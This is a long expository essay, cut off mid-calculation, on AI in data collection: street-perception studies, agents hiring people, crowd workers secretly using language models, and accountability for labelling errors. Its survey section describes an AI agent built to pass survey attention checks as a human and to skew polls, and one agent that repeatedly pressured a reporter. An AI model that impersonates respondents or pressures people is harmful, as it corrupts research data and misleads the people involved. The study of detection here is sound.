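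Han and colleagues expect a shift towards "LLM agents as sensors", which generate and contribute new data, such as feedback from citizens. An agent that collects residents' reports brings in new observations, but the residents made them. The phrase could encourage users to treat an agent's own output as a measurement.

A requester can avoid the confusion by keeping estimates in a separate column, along with the method that produced them. Each real reading should include its time, place and instrument. The requester can test the estimates by hiding some real readings and having the model predict them. This works if the hidden readings resemble the missing ones, but the model in the last row would look perfect if the requester hid readings from clear days.

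The same problem can occur when a model helps people report what they have seen. It can turn "the shelter by the chemist's is smashed again" into a record with a location and a type of damage, which saves the resident from filling in a form. If the record also requires the time of the damage, the model may invent a plausible one. The software should leave that field blank or ask the resident.

### Judging a street from a picture

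Planners also want to know which streets feel unsafe or neglected. Surveys of residents are expensive, so researchers have tested whether models can judge photographs instead.

In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (April 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe 3,000 street-view scenes from around the world. Each model described every scene under eight prompts, for a total of 72,000 descriptions. One prompt was neutral, and the other seven each had the model take the perspective of a different world region. In a second task, the models rated every scene under the same prompts for safety, liveliness, wealth, beauty, boredom and depression.

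The neutral descriptions were closest to those from the perspective of Europe and North America. On a scale where 0 means two texts have the same meaning, the average distance was 0.134 for that perspective and 0.174 for the other six. This doesn't make the neutral descriptions wrong, but a planner in Lagos or Lima should not assume that they are free of any regional perspective.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the models with people who contributed photographs and descriptions to Geograph, an archive covering Britain and Ireland. On a sentiment scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the human texts averaged 0.39 and the models' texts between 0.82 and 0.98. The models' descriptions were also much more alike. Having the models take a British perspective brought their texts only slightly closer to the human ones. The contributors had presumably stood where they took their photographs,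 so they may have known things about the place that the image did not show.

The ratings followed an existing model of human judgments fairly well for beauty (correlations of about 0.6) and poorly for boredom (about 0.3). Zhao and colleagues then tested pairs of scenes that people rank differently depending on, for example, their gender, age or country. The models gave the same ranking for every group in 81.7% of cases and reproduced the human pattern in only 2.2%. The test's design may explain some of this uniformity, because the prompts that the paper describes name regions but not genders or ages.

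#### Naming the observer

In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) had four models label 1,530 street images from 56 cities as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral prompt and then from the perspective of people of different genders, ages and races. The reference labels came from Place Pulse 2.0, a dataset in which online volunteers chose the safer-looking of two images. Under these labels, 51% of the images were unsafe. The table shows the percentage that each model labelled unsafe.

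| Model | Neutral prompt | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7 | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 46.5 |

All four models labelled far fewer images as unsafe than there were in the reference data, and when all four agreed on a wrong label, it was nearly always "safe". But the size of the gap depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Beneduce and colleagues split the volunteers' scores at the median, which makes about half of the images unsafe by definition. People asked directly whether each street was safe might also have called fewer than half unsafe.

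The comparison between cities is better evidence that the models' labels reflect real differences. Cities with more images labelled unsafe in the reference also had more labelled unsafe by the models, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71. However, the models understated the differences between cities. A planner might therefore use their ratings to choose neighbourhoods for a survey, but not to report what share of streets feel unsafe.

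The models labeled the same images very differently depending on whose perspective they were told to take. The share of images GPT-5.1 labeled unsafe was 22 percentage points higher from a woman's perspective than from a man's. Taking the perspective of a Native American raised the share for all four models, by 6 to 38 points. Labels from the neutral prompt agreed most with those from a male perspective.

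These shifts may reflect real differences in experience or stereotypes in the training data. Beneduce and colleagues cannot tell which, because the dataset does not break down ratings of these images by group. They advise against using such prompts as substitutes for residents. The two studies suggest that a model's output leaves out real disagreement when the prompt names no group, and may include false disagreement when it names one. To find out which differences are real, a city has to ask its residents.

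#### An old photograph and a visit today

The images in Place Pulse date from 2007 to 2012. A volunteer or a model that rates one of them now is judging how the street looked then, not its present condition. Replacing the volunteer with a model changes who labels the image, but the camera had already done the sensing.

A resident who walks down the same street tonight can report that a streetlight is out, the corner bar has closed or the underpass smells of smoke. Even a recent daytime photograph shows none of this. Any street rating based on an image should therefore include the image's date, so that planners do not mistake a judgment about the street in 2009 for a report on its current condition.

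### Software that hires people

Since models cannot visit a place, some of their users have connected them to people who can. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents and human customers can hire people for tasks such as inspecting a shopfront or documenting an event. The customer or agent sets the task, the location and the proof required. The platform holds the payment until the customer reviews the proof and releases the money. Mechanical Turk already let programs send questions to people in 2005, but an agent can also decide what to ask.

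Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings on 20 February. Software had submitted 99 of them (33%), through either a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A person can write a posting and have a program submit it, so these submissions do not prove that an AI agent chose the tasks. One account published 20 postings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but not necessarily an autonomous agent. The true share could also be higher than 33%, because software that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human customer.

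Workers could not tell whether a person or software had posted a task, because the platform listed the poster as human for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came from software. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, so a worker may not know who is responsible for the task.

Some postings were clearly sensing tasks. One offered $10 for geotagged photographs of a glacier, and others had workers phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address where software could collect them. But about 92% of the postings allowed remote work, so only a small share required someone to be at a particular place.

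#### How much work is done

The number of people on the platform says little about the amount of work. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that somebody signed up. The postings in February had the following status:

| Status | Postings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

The platform had recorded no worker for 35 of the 37 completed postings. Customers could close postings by hand, so some people may have done the work without being recorded. One researcher tested this by doing a small task and submitting proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. The platform was two weeks old at the time, so these figures may not describe it now.

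Other early accounts give reasons for doubt. A WIRED reporter earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick", and heise online's *Rent a human* found listings ranging from plausible jobs to nonsense probably there for publicity.

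According to the founder's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, the platform reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user. The platform shows that software can hire a person to observe something, but there is little evidence so far that this happens often.

#### Recording physical work

Robotics companies have a more obvious need for people who are physically present. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they do everyday tasks. The companies buy this footage because robots cannot learn hand movements from what is already on the internet.

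HUMXN (2026), a company that sells training data, announced in October that it would pay for some home repairs and cleaning in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, homeowners get free plumbing, electrical work or carpet cleaning, and wearable sensors record video of the repairs.

A language model could write instructions for replacing a pipe, but it has no record of how a plumber's hands moved under a particular sink. If robots can be trained successfully on recordings of such work, they may eventually be able to travel to a site and take readings there. Some of the people who make the recordings may then have to compete with those robots for jobs.

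## Knowing whether a person produced the data

Requesters test models against human labels and correct survey estimates with human answers, so they need to know that people supplied them. This is hard to tell from a web form. A worker may give the task to a model and submit its output, or an automated account may pose as a respondent. Mechanical Turk and Prolific both prohibited this, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, but requesters can enforce the rule only if they can detect violations.

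### The first estimates

The often-quoted figure that up to 46% of crowd workers use AI comes from a small experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers $1 per text to summarise medical paper abstracts in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries.

A commercial detector recognised only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers trained their own on summaries from the same task, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and 320 written by ChatGPT for the experiment. This detector was right 99% of the time on texts held back for testing. It then classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written at a cutoff of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at a cutoff of 98%.

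The range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of cutoff. The small sample creates more uncertainty than that choice, with 95% confidence intervals that run from 20% to 61% across the two cutoffs. Keystroke logs gave the result some support. They showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human.

The researchers chose summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a model, so the figure does not extend to all crowd work. A worker who only has to click "hostile" or "not hostile" would save little effort by consulting a chatbot. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the summarising task with 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023), so the problem was not confined to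 one platform.

### The same survey on two platforms

In a 2025 survey, suspected model use was far more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms in July and August. They suspected model use when a respondent copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using a model. Respondents who met at least one of these criteria made up 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

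Of the respondents suspected of using a model, 67% answered a multiple-choice reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current models answer the question easily, so these respondents had probably used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

Undeclared model use could also change a survey's findings. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, only 11% of respondents suspected of using a model wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the rest. At those rates, a researcher would report that about 28% of Prolific respondents and 14% of Mechanical Turk respondents wanted deletion. However, 41 of the 46 suspected respondents came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the unsuspected ones came from Prolific, so some of this difference may be due to the platform.

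Asking workers directly gives lower figures. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific respondents admitted to using a model. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of Prolific respondents reported no AI use, and the rest reported only minor language revisions. But workers do not always admit to using AI. In a second experiment on Prolific in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues found strong behavioural evidence that 31 workers had used a model, but only 11 of them said so.

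### What researchers notice and do

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using LLMs. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had had more opportunities to notice it.

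Most of the 44 relied on impressions. Of these signs, 28 noticed a writing style typical of AI, 28 noticed unusually fast work, and 14 saw very similar answers from different workers. Only five used detection software. Speed may be a misleading sign, because the suspected respondents in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of ten minutes and the others took six, although that difference could be due to chance.

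Researchers also disagreed about how to handle the suspect answers and the workers who submitted them. Twenty-five excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a warning label and six kept them without treating them differently. Seventeen rejected the workers' submissions, 17 blocked the workers and 13 took no action against anyone. Some researchers did more than one of these.

The 44% does not estimate how many workers use models. Researchers who had encountered the problem were more likely to answer the survey, and others may have encountered it without noticing. About half of those who gave an opinion would accept some model use, most often for correcting grammar. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not forbid it.

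### Automated respondents

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood built an AI agent that can complete a whole survey and tested it against the checks researchers normally use. The agent got past them 99.8% of the time, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

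Euronews' *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) reported that such agents could also push a poll in a chosen direction. In a close race, very few would be enough. If 510 of 1,000 people favour one candidate and 490 favour the other, adding 21 fake respondents who favour the second would reverse the lead, though they would make up only about 2% of the sample. Dimock's *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (2026) lists fake respondents among the problems facing American pollsters in November.

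In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than operating unnoticed inside a panel. A panel company can follow an account over months and compare its devices and behaviour with those of other members. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody can reproduce the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026.

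#### How many are there?

Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas AI chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Most of the flagged responses therefore probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

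Prolific funded the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and pointed out that outsiders cannot examine the detector. Rothschild and colleagues make much the same complaint about Westwood's agent. The trial used only five agents, so the detector might miss others.

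A rival study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. If people online failed at the same rate and the tests caught every agent, about 4% to 40% of respondents would be agents. But people who answer online may be more careless, or may use a model for help, so some of those who failed were probably human. In both studies, the results varied greatly by platform.

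Ordinary commercial agents are often easy to identify because they disclose that they are AI, though custom-built agents may not. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt the drone survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Agents from Anthropic and Perplexity completed 63 surveys between them and reported using AI in 61. When the survey asked for human answers only, Anthropic's Claude refused every time, while Perplexity's agent still finished 7 of 30 attempts.

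### When the human baseline contains model output

Suppose a model's labels match people's 70% of the time. The requester hires crowd workers to provide the human labels, but some of them secretly use the same model, and their labels match the requester's run of it 95% of the time. If c is the share of labels that came from the model, then

measured agreement = (1 − c) × 70% + c × 95%

| Share of "human" labels from the model | Measured agreement |
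|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 8% | 72% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 84% | 91% |

The model has not improved in any of these rows. At 40%, the requester would also wrongly choose it over a rival that matched people 75% of the time and matched the workers' model just as often. The rival would score 75% and lose to the workers' model, which would score 80%.

A requester who knew c could correct for the inflation, but estimates of c are very rough. The first Mechanical Turk estimate ranged from 20% to 61%. With a measured agreement of 80%, the true agreement could then be anywhere from 57% to 76%.

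Contamination also weakens the statistical corrections. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a human check lowered the estimated share of hateful posts from 30% to 26%. If 40% of the human labels were copies of the model's, the check would lower it only to 27.6%. The confidence interval would also be too narrow, because the model and its checkers would seem to disagree less often than they do.

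Workers' secret use of a model has a different effect when a study compares their labels with the model's instead of using them as the standard for judging it. Gilardi and colleagues used students' labels as the standard, so any crowd workers who secretly used ChatGPT would have made the gap between crowd workers and the model look smaller.

### Detection and deterrence

AI-text detectors give a probability, not proof, which makes it hard to confirm reports of suspected AI text such as de Souza Santos and Santos (2025), which covers two Prolific surveys. If agents are rare, even an accurate test can flag more honest people than agents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, and a test catches them all but also fails 2.4% of people. It would flag about 24 people along with the 10 agents. If everyone flagged were rejected, those 24 people would lose their fee, and many workers depend on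 this income. In Chan, Di and colleagues' *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), 54% of a sample of 88 Prolific workers said crowd work was their main source of income.

Detectors also need examples known to have been written by people. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) takes its human answers from three surveys conducted before 2020. Requesters can also use old datasets to test a model, but a recent model may have been trained on the published answers, and old surveys don't cover new topics.

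Researchers can ask workers not to use AI at almost no cost. In the second Prolific experiment, which had 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues made this request directly and also showed the text as an image so that workers could not copy it. Estimated AI use fell from 28% to 16%, but summaries by people who apparently complied contained fewer of the important keywords.

Disabling copy and paste worked less well for Xu and Malkin on Mechanical Turk. At least 27% of respondents still seemed to use a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Disabling paste also removes one of the best signs of model use, so Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it.

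### Identity checks and recruitment by address

Panel companies have responded by checking who their members are. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) recommends checking phone numbers, public records, locations and whether a person's answers stay consistent. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes this promise as central to such platforms' appeal. An identity check can show that an account belongs to a real person, but that person can still paste in a model's answer.

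People can also work under someone else's identity. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. Litman concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the fee.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three kinds of screening for the Pew Research Center in a survey of 11,114 people from online panels that anyone can join. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents claimed to have done. The second used an automated service to check people before the survey, and the third kept only those whose name and address matched a voter record. The last two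 columns show signs of careless or dishonest answers among the people who remained after screening.

| Screening | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave a problematic written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Automated service | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Voter record | 64% | 12% | about 12% |

Matching names to voter records made the sample worse because it removed everyone who declined to give their details, and these people were more reliable than those who agreed. Some dishonest respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly somebody else. The survey dates from November 2024, when only about 1% of written answers were recognisably AI-generated, so it mainly tests defences against careless people. A capable agent would presumably avoid the implausible answers that expose careless respondents,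 such as claiming to have been in space.

The Pew Research Center avoids most of this in its own polls by not letting people sign up and instead inviting residents of randomly chosen home addresses by post. In its example, somebody with five automated accounts on open panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, so cheating would earn at most $22 a month. Members could still use AI to write their answers, but nobody could add hundreds of fake members. This kind of recruitment is slow and expensive, and would be excessive for most labelling work.

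### Supervision and better pay

The surest way to obtain human labels is to watch people produce them, in a laboratory or an office. Gordon told Retraction Watch that abandoning online samples for in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because in-person samples are usually less diverse. This objection is serious for surveys, but less so for a validation sample in a labelling project. At the pace of the workers in the TikTok study, three supervised people could each label 500 comments in about an hour and a half. For larger jobs, Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams.

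Better pay might reduce rushing, but there is little evidence that it is enough by itself. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both platforms and still suspected 8% of respondents on one and 84% on the other. A worker's habits may depend more on what other requesters pay, which a single well-paid survey cannot change. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered experiment on the economic causes of AI use, with about 3,000 Prolific participants. It is due to run until the end of December 2026.

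Paying for a better panel may be worthwhile. Gordon and colleagues found that panels that recruit their own members supplied better human data than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' respondents. The self-recruiting panels charged more per response but cost the least per usable response.

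## Who answers for an error

When a wrong label harms somebody, an admission that mistakes happen is of little use to that person. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between two parties. One has to explain its conduct, and the other can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. For errors in labelled data, the injured person can make four demands:

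- trace the error to the labels and decisions behind it;
- explain why it happened;
- repair the data and whatever was built on it;
- compensate the people it harmed.

A company may be asked to explain an error, repair it or pay for it, and it can meet one of these demands while ignoring the others. For example, it might restore a suspended account within an hour but never find out what went wrong. There is an accountability gap when nobody has to do any of the three.

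### One error under two arrangements

Suppose a photo-sharing site wants a filter that suspends accounts for hateful posts, and needs 20,000 labelled posts to train it. The codebook has no rule for posts that quote an insult in order to condemn it, and about 400 such posts are labelled "hateful". The finished filter wrongly suspends 300 accounts. One belongs to a baker who had quoted what a customer shouted at her. She takes orders through the site and loses $2,000 in sales before she gets her account back.

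The labels could have come from crowd workers, with three voting on each post, or from another company's hosted model.

| Demand | Crowd workers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The site looks up worker IDs and votes, if it kept them | The site looks up the prompt, model version and output, if it kept them |
| Explain | The workers, if the site can reach them and they remember | The site, by running tests on the same model |
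| Repair | The site buys new labels and retrains the filter | The site reruns the model and retrains the filter |
| Compensate | The site | The site |

Tracing an error is harder than it looks in the table, because the filter learned from all 20,000 posts and no single label determined the result for the baker's post. The site can correct the 400 labels, retrain the filter and see whether it still flags her post. This test works equally well for both sources of labels.

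Workers could explain that they followed the codebook literally, but a worker who spent ten seconds on a post will probably not remember it months later. A model will produce an explanation on request, but it writes this afterwards, and the explanation may not describe what led to the label. *Irresponsible Counselors*, a 2026 paper, notes that people can describe a model's general tendencies but can't easily say why it chose one particular word. The site can learn more by submitting the same post with and without the quotation marks, or with the insult reworded, and seeing when the label changes. This test works less well on a person, who would remember the earlier versions.

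Correcting faulty labels is much cheaper with a model. At the TikTok study's prices, relabeling all 20,000 posts would cost about $3,060 with three workers per post and about $22 with GPT-5.2.

Whether the labels came from a person or an AI agent makes little difference to compensation. A worker who earned a few cents for a label cannot pay the baker $2,000, and if the site refuses to pay that worker, the site, not the baker, keeps the few cents.

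### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

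According to Matthias, this rule fails for machines that learn, because neither party can predict what they will do. One example is a lift that adapts to traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Another, closer to labelling, is a system that looks for cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and Matthias argues that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the system's limits were clear beforehand. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

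Applied to the baker, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an error only if they could have known about it and prevented it.
2. No worker judged the posts.
3. The site could not have foreseen this particular error.
4. The model's provider did not know about the task.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

#### No worker judged the posts

This is true when a model does the labelling, but it matters only if a worker would have been responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) reports the philosopher Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. A crowd worker might be to blame for a careless label. But by the argument's own standard of knowledge and control, the worker was not responsible for the baker's losses either, because the worker did not know what the labels were for, could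 not see the other votes and had no say in the suspensions.

If there is a responsibility gap, then, it existed before the model was introduced. It resembles the problem of many hands, Dennis Thompson's 1980 term for outcomes to which so many people contribute that it is hard to say who is responsible. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap reduces to this older problem and the problem of holding groups responsible.

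#### The site could not have foreseen the error

The site could have estimated how many people the filter would wrongly suspend, though it could not have known that the baker would be one of them. If the site has 300,000 innocent users and the filter wrongly suspends one in a thousand, a test on 10,000 of them would find about ten wrongful suspensions, which suggests about 300 across the site.

Matthias anticipates this reply and answers that statistics about a machine's general reliability don't guarantee against individual errors. That is correct, but the site has a duty even without such a guarantee. A company that expects to suspend about 300 innocent users can set up a fast appeals process and set money aside before it knows who they are. Cooper and colleagues warn that developers can excuse errors as an inevitable feature of machine learning, much as programmers once excused "bugs".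 This excuse becomes weaker as errors become more predictable.

The site also has more control than the lift's owner. Matthias writes mainly about machines that keep learning while they operate, but a model that labels posts does not normally learn from them. Its labels are stored in a file until somebody trains the filter, so the site has time to check a sample.

#### The provider did not know about the task

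The provider probably knew nothing about the site's codebook, but it may have known that its model often mislabeled quoted insults. If it knew and did not tell customers, it shares the blame. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that a developer may bear some of the blame for misuse of a general-purpose model if it does not make clear what the model is for.

The provider's ignorance does not excuse the site. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* proposes a "downstream principle" that whoever accepts an output is responsible for accepting it and passing it on. The paper applies this principle to software components, but it works better for companies, because software components cannot compensate anyone. The site chose the model, accepted its labels and let the resulting filter suspend people.

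#### Responsibility without fault

Suppose the site did everything right, writing a codebook that covered quotations and checking a large sample, but the filter still suspended the baker. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that even this would not leave a gap in responsibility. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver cannot tell the parents that the accident has nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

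Kiener calls this strict moral answerability and argues that it also applies to people who contributed only a little. The engineers, the managers who bought the labels and the staff who tested the filter would all owe the baker an answer. Many people would then be responsible, and the difficulty would be getting answers from all of them.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to explain the error, but it does less to meet the baker's other demands. Kiener separates answerability from blame and from legal liability, so a site that explains itself fully may still owe her nothing. Da Silva points out that an explanation does not obviously close a gap when the injured person needs redress. A separate argument for compensation is that the site, unlike the baker, profits from automatic suspensions and can spread the cost of mistakes over all its users.

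The site is therefore responsible for a lot, but the baker may be unable to hold it accountable because she doesn't know that a filter made the decision, who labelled the training data or whom to write to. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* recommends naming who is responsible for each check, including validating the model, looking for harm and keeping records, before anyone uses the system. The site could do the same and give the baker one address for complaints.

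### What crowd workers could and could not do

Crowd workers were never very accountable to people like the baker. *Taking A HIT* describes transactions on Mechanical Turk as mostly anonymous and legally ambiguous. Requesters could punish workers mainly by refusing to pay them, which they could do for any reason (Irani and Silberman, 2016, *Operating an Employer Reputation System*).

Requesters could misuse their power to reject work. In Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, workers complain that a requester rejected everything they had submitted from a batch of more than 75,000 tasks and gave no reason. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* found that workers had recorded rejections by 10 of 72 requesters, four of whom had rejected more than a quarter of the work. Requesters held workers accountable for errors but rarely had to answer to them for bad instructions.

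*DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) reports that 28% of 56 tasks had instructions that were incomplete, vague or unrelated to the task. It also describes a tool that has workers look for ambiguities before the requester releases the whole job. A worker who asked whether a quoted insult counts could have prevented the baker's suspension, although workers paid by the task had little reason to spend time on such questions.

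Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) say in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that models cannot ask for clarification, but their source for this is from 2023. A current model can point out a rule missing from the codebook if prompted to. The problem is often the software around the model, which may accept only "hateful" or "not hateful". The site could add "codebook unclear" as a third answer, or have the model review the codebook before labelling.

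Replacing workers also removes people who could report a harmful task, even if the model's labels are just as good. Suppose the codebook had told annotators to mark all criticism of the government as hateful. Several hundred workers would have seen this instruction, and any of them could have told Amazon, other workers on Turkopticon or a journalist. A model may refuse the task, as Gemini refused to fill in surveys, but only the requester sees the refusal, and the requester can try another model.

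Model logs can record the exact instructions, settings, time and output for every post, so the site can find each quoted insult and check whether somebody changed the prompt halfway through. With crowd workers, the site would have the votes but could not tell whether a worker had read the instructions or pasted the post into a chatbot. But logs help only if people keep them, and *OLAF* notes that annotation studies often leave out prompts, model versions and settings.

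### The reviewer who takes the blame

Suppose the site has a person approve each suspension. This reviewer handles 900 cases in an eight-hour shift, or 32 seconds each, and sees only the post and the words "hateful, 97%". When the baker complains, the site replies that a trained member of staff made the final decision.

The reviewer is in the position that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

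One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. A relief valve jammed open, and the control room gave the operators misleading information about the cooling water. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. Newspapers still blamed human error.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a bad handover can only count as the pilot's failure. The site's procedure assigns blame in the same way. The filter meets its accuracy target and the reviewer makes the final decision,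 so every wrongful suspension counts as the reviewer's mistake.

Elish does not claim that operators are always blameless or that the blame always falls on them. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public.

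A reviewer who approves cases without reading them deserves some blame too. But people readily accept a model's suggestions even when they have time to think, so the site should check whether its reviewers can realistically catch errors. It could mix known wrongful suspensions into their work and count how many they overturn. If nearly all reviewers miss most of these cases, the procedure is at fault. Reviewers also need to see the context of a post and be free to overrule the filter without falling behind on a quota.

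Blaming the reviewer can also leave the baker without redress, because a reviewer on an hourly wage could not compensate 300 people. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* counts cases where the law holds the wrong party liable, such as the nearest human operator, as one type of liability gap.

### When the model no longer exists

The experiment with the quotation marks works only if the site can still run the model that produced the labels, and providers regularly withdraw old models. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched biomedical abstracts for named models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of these, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after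 its retirement. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 11 December 2026, only 16 months later.

The figures exclude papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose results nobody could reproduce with confidence. They also don't account for silent updates, in which the provider changes a model but keeps its name. An auditor who resubmits the baker's post after such an update might get "not hateful" and wrongly conclude that the site had altered its records. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises researchers to record the version and prompt, but warns that recovering old outputs may still be difficult.

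An auditor can still read saved labels after the model is no longer available, but cannot find out how it would have labelled a slightly different post. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with human annotators, whom a researcher can recruit again or replace with people who have had the same training. However, new workers would not reproduce the old labels exactly, since crowd workers often disagree about the same text.

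Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing a backup model with downloadable weights in advance. They tested nine labelling tasks from management research, and whenever a closed model did best, at least one downloadable model had no statistically detectable difference in performance. This is useful for continuing a project, but the samples were typically only 100 to 200 documents. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of posts and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on

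2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

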